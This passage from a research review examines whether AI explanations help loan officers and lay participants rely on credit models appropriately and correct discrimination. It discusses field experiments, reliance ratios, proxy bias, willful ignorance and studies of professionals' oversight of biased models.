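However, this does not explain why reasons reduced collaborative value when information was limited. An officer with 12 familiar items has probably considered most of them in her first decision. Seeing one again as a reason may lead her to count it twice, as lay participants in Bauer and colleagues' investment game seem to have done with competitiveness. The reasons might also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. This is possible even though Lu states that overall disagreement barely changed, because disagreement could have fallen when officers had the small file and risen when they had the large one.

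Another experiment from Lu's group suggests that a harder task does not always make officers think more. In *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications while the researchers varied the share of applicants who wrote with help from a language model. When that share was 60 to 75 percent, the applications became harder to tell apart. The evaluators put in less effort, became more reluctant to approve loans, and made worse decisions. They seem to have felt less able to distinguish good applicants from bad ones. A large file may encourage careful thought only if officers believe they can find something useful in it.

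Researchers could separate these accounts by showing officers random reasons as a placebo, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did with fraud analysts. If explanations work by directing attention, random reasons should help little, because they would usually point officers to the wrong items. If officers improve even with random reasons, explanations are more likely to work by making them stop and think. Researchers could also record which items officers open and for how long.

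### What happened to the gender gap

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, gender gaps shrank when officers had both rich information and explanations. W. P. Carey News traces the gaps to online gaming, which the model treated as a key factor in creditworthiness. Men are more likely than women to play, so the model's decisions were biased when it acted alone, though the article does not specify which gender they favoured.

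If gaming counted in an applicant's favour, a woman with a steady income and no missed payments might receive a poor score partly because she bought no gaming cards. An officer who sees this among the reasons can ask whether it matters given the rest of the file, but one who sees only the recommendation cannot know that gaming played a part.

Lu and Zhang attribute the smaller gap to officers' active rethinking, but officers may also have had their own preference. Lu's summary also describes a separate study of microloan decisions, in which Hu, Huang, Li and Lu found that human evaluators favoured female applicants. Some of this came from a preference for women and some from beliefs about them. In simulations, removing either source made lending fairer and raised the platform's profits.

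If the officers in *1 + 1 > 2?* favoured women and the model favoured men, adding officers could narrow the gender gap without any rethinking. The rise in accuracy is some evidence for Lu and Zhang's explanation, since a general preference for one gender would usually cause mistakes. But if the model underrated women, a preference for them could also raise accuracy by correcting the model's errors.

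The result also depends on the extra data. The 60 items that made the model more accurate included online gaming, which introduced a new source of bias. With the small file, officers would have had no gaming bias to correct.

### Are these two independent results?

The papers share two authors, a research grant and a very similar design, which compares small and large files, with and without explanations. They may also share a partner company or some of the data, though this is not stated in either abstract. Until that is clear, it would be unwise to treat the second paper as a replication of the first. An error in how one company recorded repayments, for example, could affect both.

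One paper reports a pattern in officers' overrides and the other a difference in default rates, so each adds something. But both report that explanations help mainly when information is rich, and that finding most needs testing by another team at another lender.

### Would the results hold at a bank?

A bank could easily resemble the condition in which reasons lowered collaborative value. If its model uses a dozen standard inputs, a trained underwriter may know them all well, and a list of the top four would add little. A bank with much larger files might benefit more, but its extra data would probably be financial statements and account records, which underwriters already know how to read. By contrast, few of the microloan officers had ever seen data on caffeine purchases or trips to the cinema.

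Experience could also change how officers respond. Lu told W. P. Carey News that experienced people and experts in a field tend to distrust AI. If underwriters already override too often, even well-chosen reasons might not reduce their overrides to a level that helps.

Many banks also show officers the recommendation from the start, while the officers in *The Power of Disagreement* had to decide alone first. Deciding first may have helped them notice conflicts with the recommendation, because they had already formed a view of the applicant. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it cannot show whether explanations would work as well without it.

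Another difference is contact with the borrower. The officers studied by Chen and colleagues got their soft information this way, whereas those in the microloan experiment seem to have gained their advantage by reading recorded data in a new way. An underwriter who can phone the applicant could ask about a strange reason in the explanation and learn things that aren't in the file, but she might also rely on the conversation and ignore the reasons.

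Lu advises lenders with little data to consider whether to spend their budget on a better model or on more data, and says they do not always need to motivate officers to work with AI. The difference in reported default rates between officers and the model was more than twice the further gain from combining them.

*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* may provide new evidence. The trial planned to cover 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications, with an AI assistant trained on the bank's past lending. Half of the officers would work without the assistant, and two groups of 50 would each use a different version of it. The registration does not specify how the versions differ. Comparing these two groups would test explanations directly if only one version gives reasons. If both give the same kind of reasons, the trial can measure the assistant's overall effect but not the effect of its explanations.

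## Do explanations make trust match the model's accuracy?

The field experiments with loan officers measured how well people and a model decided together. Laboratory studies can use cases with known outcomes to test the narrower question of whether an explanation leads people to follow a model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Most of these studies use lay participants. Explanations seem to help people reject a model's mistakes in some studies, but in others people feel more confident and catch fewer mistakes.

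### Two ratios for reliance

Suppose an officer decides 20 old loan applications alone, sees the model's recommendation for each, and then makes a final decision. Her initial decision and the model's recommendation are both right on 9 applications and both wrong on 2. Only the model is right on another 5, and only she is right on the last 4. Relative AI reliance is the share of the 5 on which she switches to the model's correct answer, and relative self-reliance is the share of the 4 on which she keeps her own correct answer.

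The table shows three ways her final decisions could turn out, assuming that she never changes a decision the model agrees with.

| What she sees | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 14 of 20 |
| Recommendation and a persuasive explanation | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 14 of 20 |
| Recommendation and an explanation that exposes errors | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 16 of 20 |

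She gets 14 decisions right in each of the first two rows, but she makes different mistakes. With the recommendation alone, she keeps too many of her own errors. With the persuasive explanation, she corrects two of those errors but also abandons two correct decisions she would otherwise have kept. She improves only in the third row.

The sum of the two ratios is a quick check of how well the officer tells good advice from bad. Someone who switched to the model equally often whether it was right or wrong would total 100 percent, for example 70 and 30. The officer's totals are 115, 105 and 155 percent, so the persuasive explanation made her slightly worse at telling the two apart.

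Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 take this approach. Another 10 look only at whether people's final decisions followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. That simpler method would count the 2 applications that the officer and the model both got wrong as over-reliance, even though she had made the same decisions before seeing the advice. The ratios avoid this problem but are calculated from few cases, so one different decision among the 4 in the example would change relative self-reliance by 25 percentage points.

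### Liking an explanation

A trust questionnaire can't reveal any of these differences. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people played a loan approval game with two models, one about 90 percent accurate and the other about 65 percent. On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.98 among people who saw no explanation and 4.22 among those who could question the model.

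Each of those averages combines ratings of both models, so it doesn't show whether people trusted the better model more. The game logged every decision, but the paper doesn't report how often people followed right or wrong recommendations. It reports that participants were more accepting of the weaker model when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. Only about four people saw each kind of explanation, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

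In *Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025), seven people acted as loan applicants and then gave interviews. They particularly liked explanations they could question. However, a person can enjoy questioning a model and still accept its wrong answer, and neither study tested whether this happened.

### Four kinds of explanation in one loan task

Researchers have used loan decisions to study reliance on models since at least 2019, when Green and Chen had participants decide alone and then again with a model's advice. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, cite that work but showed the advice from the start, to test explanations without the extra thought that a first decision may prompt. Their data therefore lack the first decisions needed to calculate the two ratios.

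The 288 lay participants, who had little experience of loan approval, each decided eight practice applications with feedback and then eight more without it. One group worked without the model. The other five groups saw the model's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation, and its 83 percent accuracy on test data. Four of those five also saw an explanation: similar past applicants, a SHAP feature attribution, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals.

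Cau and Spano deliberately chose applications on which the model was right only 62.5 percent of the time, and didn't tell participants this. People who trusted the stated accuracy would therefore trust the model too much, unless something on the screen helped them notice its mistakes.

Participants' odds of following a recommendation were about 3.4 times as high when the model's stated confidence was high as when it was low, and they found the high-confidence decisions easier. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these eight applications, since the model was right on two of the four with high confidence and three of the four with low confidence.

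Explanations had less effect. Feature attributions did not significantly improve accuracy, though Cau and Spano had expected them to work best. They report in their abstract that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, but the evidence is weak. The *p*-value was 0.0149, above the threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons between the groups also found no significant differences.

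A follow-up analysis that separated correct recommendations from incorrect ones is more encouraging for counterfactuals. Cau and Spano conclude from it that counterfactuals led people to follow correct recommendations more often, but may also have made them less accurate when the model was correct. The two conclusions contradict each other, because following a correct recommendation to approve or reject is itself a correct decision.

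The coefficients have a simpler reading if the analysis used wrong recommendations as its baseline, as its wording suggests. In that case, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the model was wrong, but by only 0.03 (0.87 − 0.84) when it was right. They would then have helped people reject wrong recommendations without making them less likely to accept correct ones, which is what calibrated reliance requires. This result is exploratory, and each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so it needs to be repeated with more cases.

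Participants also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature attributions. If counterfactuals did help, a lender that chose the type people rated clearer would have picked the less useful one.

### More detail and fewer mistakes caught

The largest experiment on explained credit decisions comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit. Participants saw five applications, each with the applicant's details, an algorithm's decision and an explanation. They earned money for correctly accepting or challenging the decisions.

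Two of the decisions were right, an approval and a rejection. The other three were wrong rejections. In the first, the algorithm used a record of a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In the second, it used only debt collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, the sources of that data and the averages for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used them. The second showed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined parts of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table's first column gives the percentage for the simplest explanation, and the other columns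 give the difference from it in percentage points.

| | All available data | Important features | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correct approval correctly | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Judged correct rejection correctly | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Caught reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Caught failure to use relevant data | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
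| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Showing people which features the algorithm had used helped them slightly with the false record, which they could check against the applicant's details, but hurt them when the algorithm's logic was at fault. People who saw the features were still more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and more of them thought they had enough information.

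Of those who saw only the list of data, 67 percent could identify the algorithm's most important feature, and the other explanations raised that figure by 16 to 18 percentage points. But people who understood the algorithm better were worse at noticing that it had performed badly.

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons. Extra information gives people more to read, so an error is harder to spot. A description of the algorithm's logic may also lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it rather than whether the logic makes sense. The second idea fits well with the finding that adding the decision rule did the most damage when the algorithm had correctly followed a bad rule. The experiment did not test either idea directly.

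The results are a limited guide to lending. Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment can compare kinds of explanation but can't show whether any explanation is better than none. In the two cases of faulty logic, participants could not look up the right answer, and Belton and colleagues defined it using predictions from their own simplified model. All three errors were wrong rejections, but an officer also has to catch wrong approvals. She also doesn't have an applicant's personal reason to object to a refusal.

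### Convincing reasons for wrong recommendations

The FCA's decision rule was completely faithful because it was the rule the algorithm used. A more faithful explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that people will notice a wrong recommendation. It accurately shows why the model made its mistake, but people still have to recognise that the reason is a bad one.

People sometimes notice a mistake because the model's output clashes with what they have read themselves. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), expected explanations to make such clashes more obvious. They asked 218 people with an interest in recruitment to rate six job applicants after reading each applicant's CV and a system's suitability score. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40 percent too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw explanations.

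Participants moved further from the system's score when it was wrong, so they noticed a problem. But those who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference. The explanations seem to have led participants to give wrong scores more weight, without making it clearer that those scores conflicted with the CV.

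This experiment used ratings, so participants could compromise between their own view and the system's. A credit officer can do the same when she sets an amount or an interest rate. Suppose a model advises lending the bakery owner $1,200 when $2,000 would be sensible. An officer who would lend $1,800 after seeing only the recommendation might lend $1,500 after also reading a convincing list of reasons. Either amount would be an override, so a count of overrides would miss the change.

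An explanation can also be wrong when the recommendation is right. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that extends the two reliance ratios to cover this. For example, a language model might generate an explanation that the delivery driver's regular income counted against him, when it lowered his estimated risk. The officer would be right to reject that reason, but she might then override a sound recommendation. If experimenters record only whether the recommendation was right, they will classify the override as under-reliance and may not realise that a faulty explanation caused it.

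### Knowledge about lending

In the FCA experiment, people did best overall with the explanation that contained the least information about the algorithm and the most about the data. In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), Dikmen and Burns tested the related idea of giving people knowledge about the task itself. Lay participants used an AI assistant to invest in a simulated peer-to-peer lending market, where individuals fund other people's loans. Some also had access to knowledge that expert decision makers had identified as useful.

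Those participants relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, and said they trusted it less, but their overall investing performance did not improve. They may have lost the benefit by also rejecting some good advice, or the gain from avoiding a few bad investments may have been too small to detect.

Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, seems to describe the same experiment. The 60 participants saw the expert knowledge on a separate display, within the assistant, or not at all. The thesis also reports less reliance on wrong advice, but it differs from the other account on performance and trust, saying that task performance improved and that the effect on people's perceptions of the AI was limited.

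The shared result makes sense because expert knowledge gives people something to compare the recommendation with. An officer can see from a feature attribution that a short credit history raised the driver's risk by 0.4 on the log-odds scale. A note that young immigrants often have short histories for reasons unrelated to repayment would help her decide whether his short history matters. An experienced officer may already know this and would probably gain less from the note than a beginner.

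### Knowing when to hand over a decision

An explanation might also improve reliance by changing how people see their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested this on people who worked in finance or insurance, though not necessarily as credit officers. The researchers recruited 200 of them online in April 2025 and kept 152 after removing inattentive participants. For each of 30 past LendingClub loans, participants chose either to predict repayment themselves or to delegate the prediction to a model. They chose before seeing the model's prediction, so the experiment measured delegation, not overrides.

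Half of the participants first saw SHAP charts showing how each input affected the model's predictions on average, with short written descriptions and three example loans. They received no explanations for the loans they then decided. The other half saw the same examples and predictions but no explanations.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of own accuracy | 11.8 points | 4.2 points |
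| Predictions handed to the model | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Correct predictions overall | 63.2% | 66.0% |

Participants expected the model to be right about 69 percent of the time, whether or not they saw the explanations. Those who saw them became less sure of themselves and handed over to the model more of the loans that people tend to get wrong.

Even with explanations, participants were poor at telling hard loans from easy ones. On the harder loans, which earlier participants had judged correctly only 46.2 percent of the time, explanations reduced average confidence from 67.5 to 61.0 percent. On the easier loans, which earlier participants had judged correctly 80.5 percent of the time, confidence fell from 69.8 to 66.2 percent. So explanations reduced overconfidence on the hard loans but increased underconfidence on the easy ones. The confidence gap between easy and hard loans grew from 2.3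 to 5.2 points, still far smaller than the accuracy gap of about 34 points.

Confidence fell mainly among participants who thought that the model reasoned differently from them. In experiments by Bauer and colleagues, by contrast, people learned most from explanations that agreed with what they already believed. *Knowing (Not) to Know* suggests that the format may explain the difference. Bauer's participants saw reasons for one prediction at a time, whereas participants in this study saw the model's overall logic before they began. However, the researchers did not control who saw a disagreement with the model. They relied on participants' own reports, and those who noticed a disagreement may have differed from the rest in other ways.

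In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 149 German real estate agents chose whether to predict apartment prices themselves or leave them to a model. Explanations raised their trust in the model by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. This increase accounted for about 31 percent of the rise in delegation, but it did not help explain why the agents became better at choosing which apartments to leave to the model. Better knowledge of their own limits explained part of that improvement.

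When agents and the model shared the work, explanations reduced the average error from about €335,000 to €184,000. If the agents had left every apartment to the model, the average error would have been about €114,000. Explanations helped the agents divide the work better, but the agents and model together still did worse than the model would have done alone.

When an officer has already seen the recommendation, lower confidence in her own judgment will probably lead her to correct more of her mistakes, which raises her relative AI reliance, but it may also lead her to give up more decisions that she had right. Whether she improves depends on whether she doubts the decisions she got wrong. In the finance experiment, doubts were about mistaken decisions only slightly more often than before.

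### From lay participants to credit officers

In a 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis summarize which methods improve reliance and list explanations by feature and by example under "No Effect". They also note that studies have often reported over-reliance when people see explanations. But nearly all of those 22 experiments used lay participants, and 7 used a simulated AI instead of a working model.

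Reinhard and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, collected 107 experiments and arranged their measures in a chain. Explanations affect perceptions such as trust and understanding, which affect behaviour such as reliance, which affects outcomes such as accuracy. They argue that research has not made these links clear. The loan studies show why each link needs its own test. The FCA's participants understood the algorithm better but were worse at judging it, and the real estate agents' extra trust led them to delegate more without getting better at choosing when to delegate.

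Some results from lay participants probably do apply to officers. In the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, explanations made professional fraud analysts more confident without improving their decisions. Inexperience also isn't the only cause of the problem with the FCA's decision rule, since an expert can confirm that a model followed its policy and forget to question the policy. An officer would be more likely than a member of the public to find it odd that a model ignored an income of £280,000. But she may also have seen the model make many correct recommendations, so she would have less reason to look for such an omission.

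Laboratory tasks also give participants little information, which is another reason for caution. Cau and Spano's applications had eleven features, and the loans in *Knowing (Not) to Know* had six. In the field experiments with loan officers, explanations helped only when the file was large. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate how much explanations can help an officer who has 70 items to read.

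Laboratory models are also wrong unusually often. The algorithm made a mistake in three of the FCA's five cases, and the system in the recruitment study was wrong about half the applicants. Researchers need errors to measure over-reliance, but a lender's officers would see far fewer. This changes the value of an explanation even if officers respond to it as the participants did.

To see how, suppose the officer with two reliance ratios from the start of this discussion reviews the 1,000 applications from the earlier example, where an officer and a model judged separately. Only she was wrong about 110, only the model was wrong about 60, and both were wrong about 40.

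| Explanation | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 75% | 66 + 15 + 40 = 121 |
| Persuasive | 80% | 25% | 22 + 45 + 40 = 107 |
| Exposes errors | 80% | 75% | 22 + 15 + 40 = 77 |

On the 20 applications, the persuasive explanation made no difference to accuracy. Here it removes 14 errors, because the model is right in most of the disagreements. The officer still makes more errors than the 100 the model would make alone. Only the explanation that exposes errors gives the officer and model any collaborative value.

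To apply a laboratory result, a lender therefore needs to know how often its officers and its model disagree, and which is usually right when they do. It can check which was right only on loans it granted.

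## Do explanations help officers notice and correct discrimination?

A model can predict repayment well overall and still treat women worse than men, or one ethnic group worse than another. An officer has to notice this before she can correct it. That is hard because she reviews one application at a time, and discrimination is often visible only across many.

In experiments, explanations that listed a protected trait, such as sex or race, as a reason have helped people notice bias. Explanations have helped much less when another input stood in for the trait, and people who noticed bias did not always make fairer decisions. Apart from the narrower gender gap in Lu and Zhang's field experiment, the evidence on the effect of changing explanations comes from people recruited for a study, not from officers at work.

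### A neutral reason that stands in for sex

Many models never receive an applicant's sex or race. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, note that US law bars lenders from considering gender in loan decisions. But other inputs, which researchers call proxies, can carry much of the same information. For example, a postcode can stand in for race, and the length of a credit history for age.

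Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's risk of default, based partly on time in their current job, and rejects anyone whose risk is 20 percent or higher. A woman and a man apply with the same income and debts. She started her job a year ago, after a long maternity leave, and he has been in his for six years.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline log-odds | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Card utilisation | +0.2 | +0.2 |
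| Time in current job | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| Estimated risk of default | 23% | 15% |
| Recommendation | Reject | Approve |

The explanation is faithful, and sex does not appear in it. A counterfactual would add only that she needs about two more years in the job.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply. The model rejects everyone who is new to a job, which includes 300 of the women and 100 of the men, and approves 80 percent of the rest, or 560 women and 720 men. The women's approval rate is therefore 78 percent of the men's. Goyal and colleagues cite a US rule that treats a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact, but an officer reading one file doesn't see any of these figures.

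The model's estimate may even be right on average. Suppose 200 of the 300 women had returned from maternity leave and 12 percent of them would default, compared with 34 percent of the other 200 people who were new to a job. The average for all 400 is 23 percent. But the model has refused 200 women whose risk is well below the cutoff, because it cannot distinguish them from the riskier group. An officer could do so if she saw the reason and asked about it. She would have to base her decision on the maternity leave, not the applicant's sex, since the other 100 women are as risky as the 100 men.

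*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), which used bank loans to test explanations, notes that the common kinds (scorecard points, Shapley values and counterfactuals) all fail to detect unequal treatment when sex is not an input to the model.

A readable model has the same problem. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The simplest, a logistic regression, did not use sensitive attributes, yet its ratio for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group was only 0.67. A neural network ranked borrowers more accurately but had a ratio of 0.58. Giving some training cases more weight raised the ratio to 0.85 with little loss of accuracy. Alcarva found the gap by comparing groups, which an officer can't do from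 the reasons for a single score.

Explanations can also be designed to detect such gaps. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) examines how a regulator might use explanations to control a lender's credit scores. When the regulator used a targeted explanation, the lender could choose a complex model and the disparity would still be smaller than under the regulator's preferred simple, fully explainable model. The paper compares models, so it doesn't show what officers would do with a targeted explanation.

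### Noticing bias and going along with it

Goyal and colleagues tested whether people notice a proxy for gender. Their 350 lay participants predicted whether borrowers on Prosper, a US lending website, would repay on time. The researchers assigned invented genders to the borrowers in real loans so that women were late more often than men. Some participants saw an invented university, which could be a women's college, instead of the borrower's gender. In each set of ten borrowers, a model predicted that 40 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men would repay on time, a ratio of 0.67.

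Some participants also saw a chart of how each feature had contributed to the prediction. The chart made people more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but did not significantly change how fair they thought the model was when it used university. In both cases, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women than people who saw only the prediction, which made their decisions less equal.

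Goyal and colleagues suggest that the reasons helped people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them. This fits with Dolan (2026), *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, which reports that observers felt less outrage when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They were even more forgiving when they learned how the algorithm had picked up its bias from historical data.

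Participants who saw the chart were also more accurate, but this is probably partly because of how the researchers built the data. They had invented records in which women paid late more often than men, so participants who agreed with the model's harsher predictions for women would tend to score better. The records were meant to resemble biased historical ones, and anyone who predicts such records accurately will repeat their bias.

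After the first ten borrowers, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the 80 percent test. They also told some of those who saw universities which ones were associated with women. People who learned both facts but had no chart now considered the model unfair, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal. Those who also had the chart recognized the unfairness and made fairer decisions. The chart seems to have become useful once they knew what to look for.

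No group went through both rounds without a disclosure, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that disclosure might help in the maternity leave example. If the lender told the officer that its model approves women less often, and that women are more likely to be new to a job, she would know which reason to ask about.

### When a visible trait prompts the wrong override

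An officer who sees a protected trait among the reasons may still override the wrong recommendations. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl studied this with a task unrelated to lending, predicting people's occupations. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an AI system predicted from 134,436 biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants then read biographies and chose whether to override the prediction. Some keywords behind the predictions were relevant to the job, such as "research" and "schools", and others were related to gender, such as "he" and "she".

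Goyal and colleagues report that people thought the AI was less fair when the explanation highlighted gender. Those who thought it less fair also overrode it more, even when overriding it made the final decisions less fair.

Suppose the AI correctly predicts that a woman is a professor, and "she" is one of the highlighted words. A participant who objects to that word and answers "teacher" has replaced a correct prediction with a stereotype. A credit officer would make a similar mistake by rejecting a woman's application because her sex was listed among the reasons for approving it. The officer can see from the list that the model used the applicant's sex, but also needs to check whether it counted for or against her and whether the recommendation is wrong.

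### Choosing not to see the reasons

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, recruited people online to act as loan officers for a private US lender. Their answers could determine the outcome of real $10,000 loans. Many of the participants could choose whether to see an explanation, a choice that researchers make in many experiments.

Each participant considered two borrowers, one classed by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. The trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), defines following the recommendation as approving only one loan and overriding it as approving both. The plan was to recruit 2,500 people, half of whom would receive a bonus unrelated to repayment and half a bonus that depended on it. *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study, gives the amounts as a fixed $0.50 for the first group and $1.00 for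 the second if the loan was repaid.

Chan also varied what the explanation contained. The vaguest version only described how a neural network predicts risk. Another added a SHAP account of the financial reasons for the high-risk rating, and a third included race and gender in that account. Some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and others could choose whether to see one.

When the reasons showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6 percent increase, which implies that the share treating them equally rose from about 18 to about 26 percent. Changes in the AI's perceived accuracy did not explain the increase. Most participants still followed the AI's recommendation, even when they could see the penalty for race and gender.

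Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the AI's prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Altiorem's figures imply that about 54 percent of them avoided it, compared with about 45 percent of participants with fixed pay. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80 percent of participants chose to see the prediction and only about 45 percent chose to see the explanation, slightly fewer than Altiorem's figures suggest.

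The effect of pay weakened when Chan described the explanation as purely financial, and it almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. So people probably didn't skip the explanation just because they found it dull or doubted that it would help.

Chan interprets this as willful ignorance, which explains how the model's reasons could both prompt people to override it and put them off reading those reasons. Someone who doesn't know why the model marked a borrower down can follow its advice, hope for the bonus and still think of herself as fair. If she learns that race counted against the borrower, she must either risk the bonus by overriding the model or knowingly let the borrower be penalized for race.

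As a rough calculation, suppose that 1,000 recommendations penalise a borrower's race or gender, and that seeing the reasons always raises the override rate by 7.4 points. If everyone sees the reasons, there are 74 extra overrides. If people can choose whether to see them, there are only about 41 with fixed pay and 34 when pay depends on repayment. This assumes that people who avoided the explanation would have reacted to it like everyone else. They might have overridden more often, which could be why they avoided it.

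Avoiding the explanation did not protect people from blame. Other participants could pay a small amount to cut a decision maker's bonus. On average, they took away 13.3 percent of the earnings of decision makers who were paid based on loan repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the recommendation.

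A credit officer has far more than a dollar at stake, and her employer may reward or punish an override. The Chinese small-business lender that began judging officers partly on default rates in 2024 gave them an incentive similar to the one in Chan's experiment. Rewarding officers for better loan performance could therefore make them less willing to look for discrimination. But Chan's participants were not working officers, and those with fixed pay lost nothing by approving both loans. Their choices also do not show whether the high-risk borrower would have repaid, so an override here means only that a participant rejected the recommendation, whether or not the prediction was wrong.

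### Undervaluing reasons that complete the picture

People may also skip an explanation because they don't realise how useful it would be. Chan tested this in a second experiment, in which fairness did not conflict with pay. The plan registered in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) was for 1,000 participants to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the borrower high risk, and the borrower's record showed a two-year gap in employment.

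Participants stated how much they would pay for a one-line explanation naming the main reason for the label. Chan used a standard method in which a random price determines whether the person buys, so nobody gains by overstating or understating the explanation's value to them. Participants then read a free private note revealing that the borrower had spent the gap in an accredited training programme and had not been dismissed, and priced the explanation again.

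The note should have made the explanation more valuable, because the note mattered only if the gap had caused the label. In that case the label was probably too harsh, since the model had learned from data in which gaps usually meant dismissal.

In an invented example, the gap causes half of all high-risk labels, and 60 percent of borrowers with the label default, whether or not the gap caused it. Without the note, a participant should predict default either way, so the explanation cannot improve the prediction. Now suppose the note means that the risk is 20 percent if the gap caused the label and still 60 percent if it did not.

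| Participant has read the note and | Best prediction | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the cause of the label | Repaid | 60% |
| Knows that the gap caused it | Repaid | 80% |
| Knows that something else caused it | Defaulted | 60% |

Knowing the cause raises the average chance of being right from 60 to 70 percent. Yet after reading the note, participants were willing to pay 25.6 percent less for the explanation. Those whom Chan had guided through the two possibilities were willing to pay 23.7 percent more. Chan concludes that people failed to think through what they would do in each case.

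Everyone said how much they would pay for the explanation before and after seeing the note, so some of the fall could reflect fading curiosity. The rise in the guided group suggests that fading curiosity doesn't explain all of the fall, although the guidance may also have hinted to its members that they should pay more.

A credit officer is in much the same position when she learns about an applicant's maternity leave over the phone. The leave matters to the recommendation only if time in the job drove the score, which she could check in the list of reasons. If she behaves like Chan's participants, she may feel that the phone call has made the list unnecessary. Chan's participants had no practice at combining the two, and officers who do so every day might learn to avoid this mistake.

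### Bank staff and an openly biased model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct for a biased model. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and 706 from human resources. They randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive recommendations from a "fair" model, and 477 to receive recommendations from a "generic" one. Both models came with explanations, so the experiment varied the recommendation and not the explanation.

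In the lending version, members of the public had earlier played a game in which they received 100 units of money, turned them into 300 and returned as much as they liked. The banking professionals made 12 choices, each between two of these "applicants", and earned what one of their chosen applicants had returned. The human resources professionals chose whom to hire for a task that involved adding numbers.

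The generic model used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The fair model used neither input. Participants saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, so with the generic model the screen could show a double minus next to "Female". The researchers also warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

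Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear bias | Bias not reduced |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic model reversed the direction of the gender bias, even though the screen showed its preference for men and participants had been warned about it. The experiment cannot show whether the grades made this better or worse, because every recommendation came with them.

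The reversal occurred even though participants followed the models only loosely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. Their regressions give this limited support, because participants' stated preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with either model as without one.

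Thirteen participants later joined interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representatives of their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Pay had a similar effect in Chan's experiment, but here the pressure came from loyalty or the job itself.

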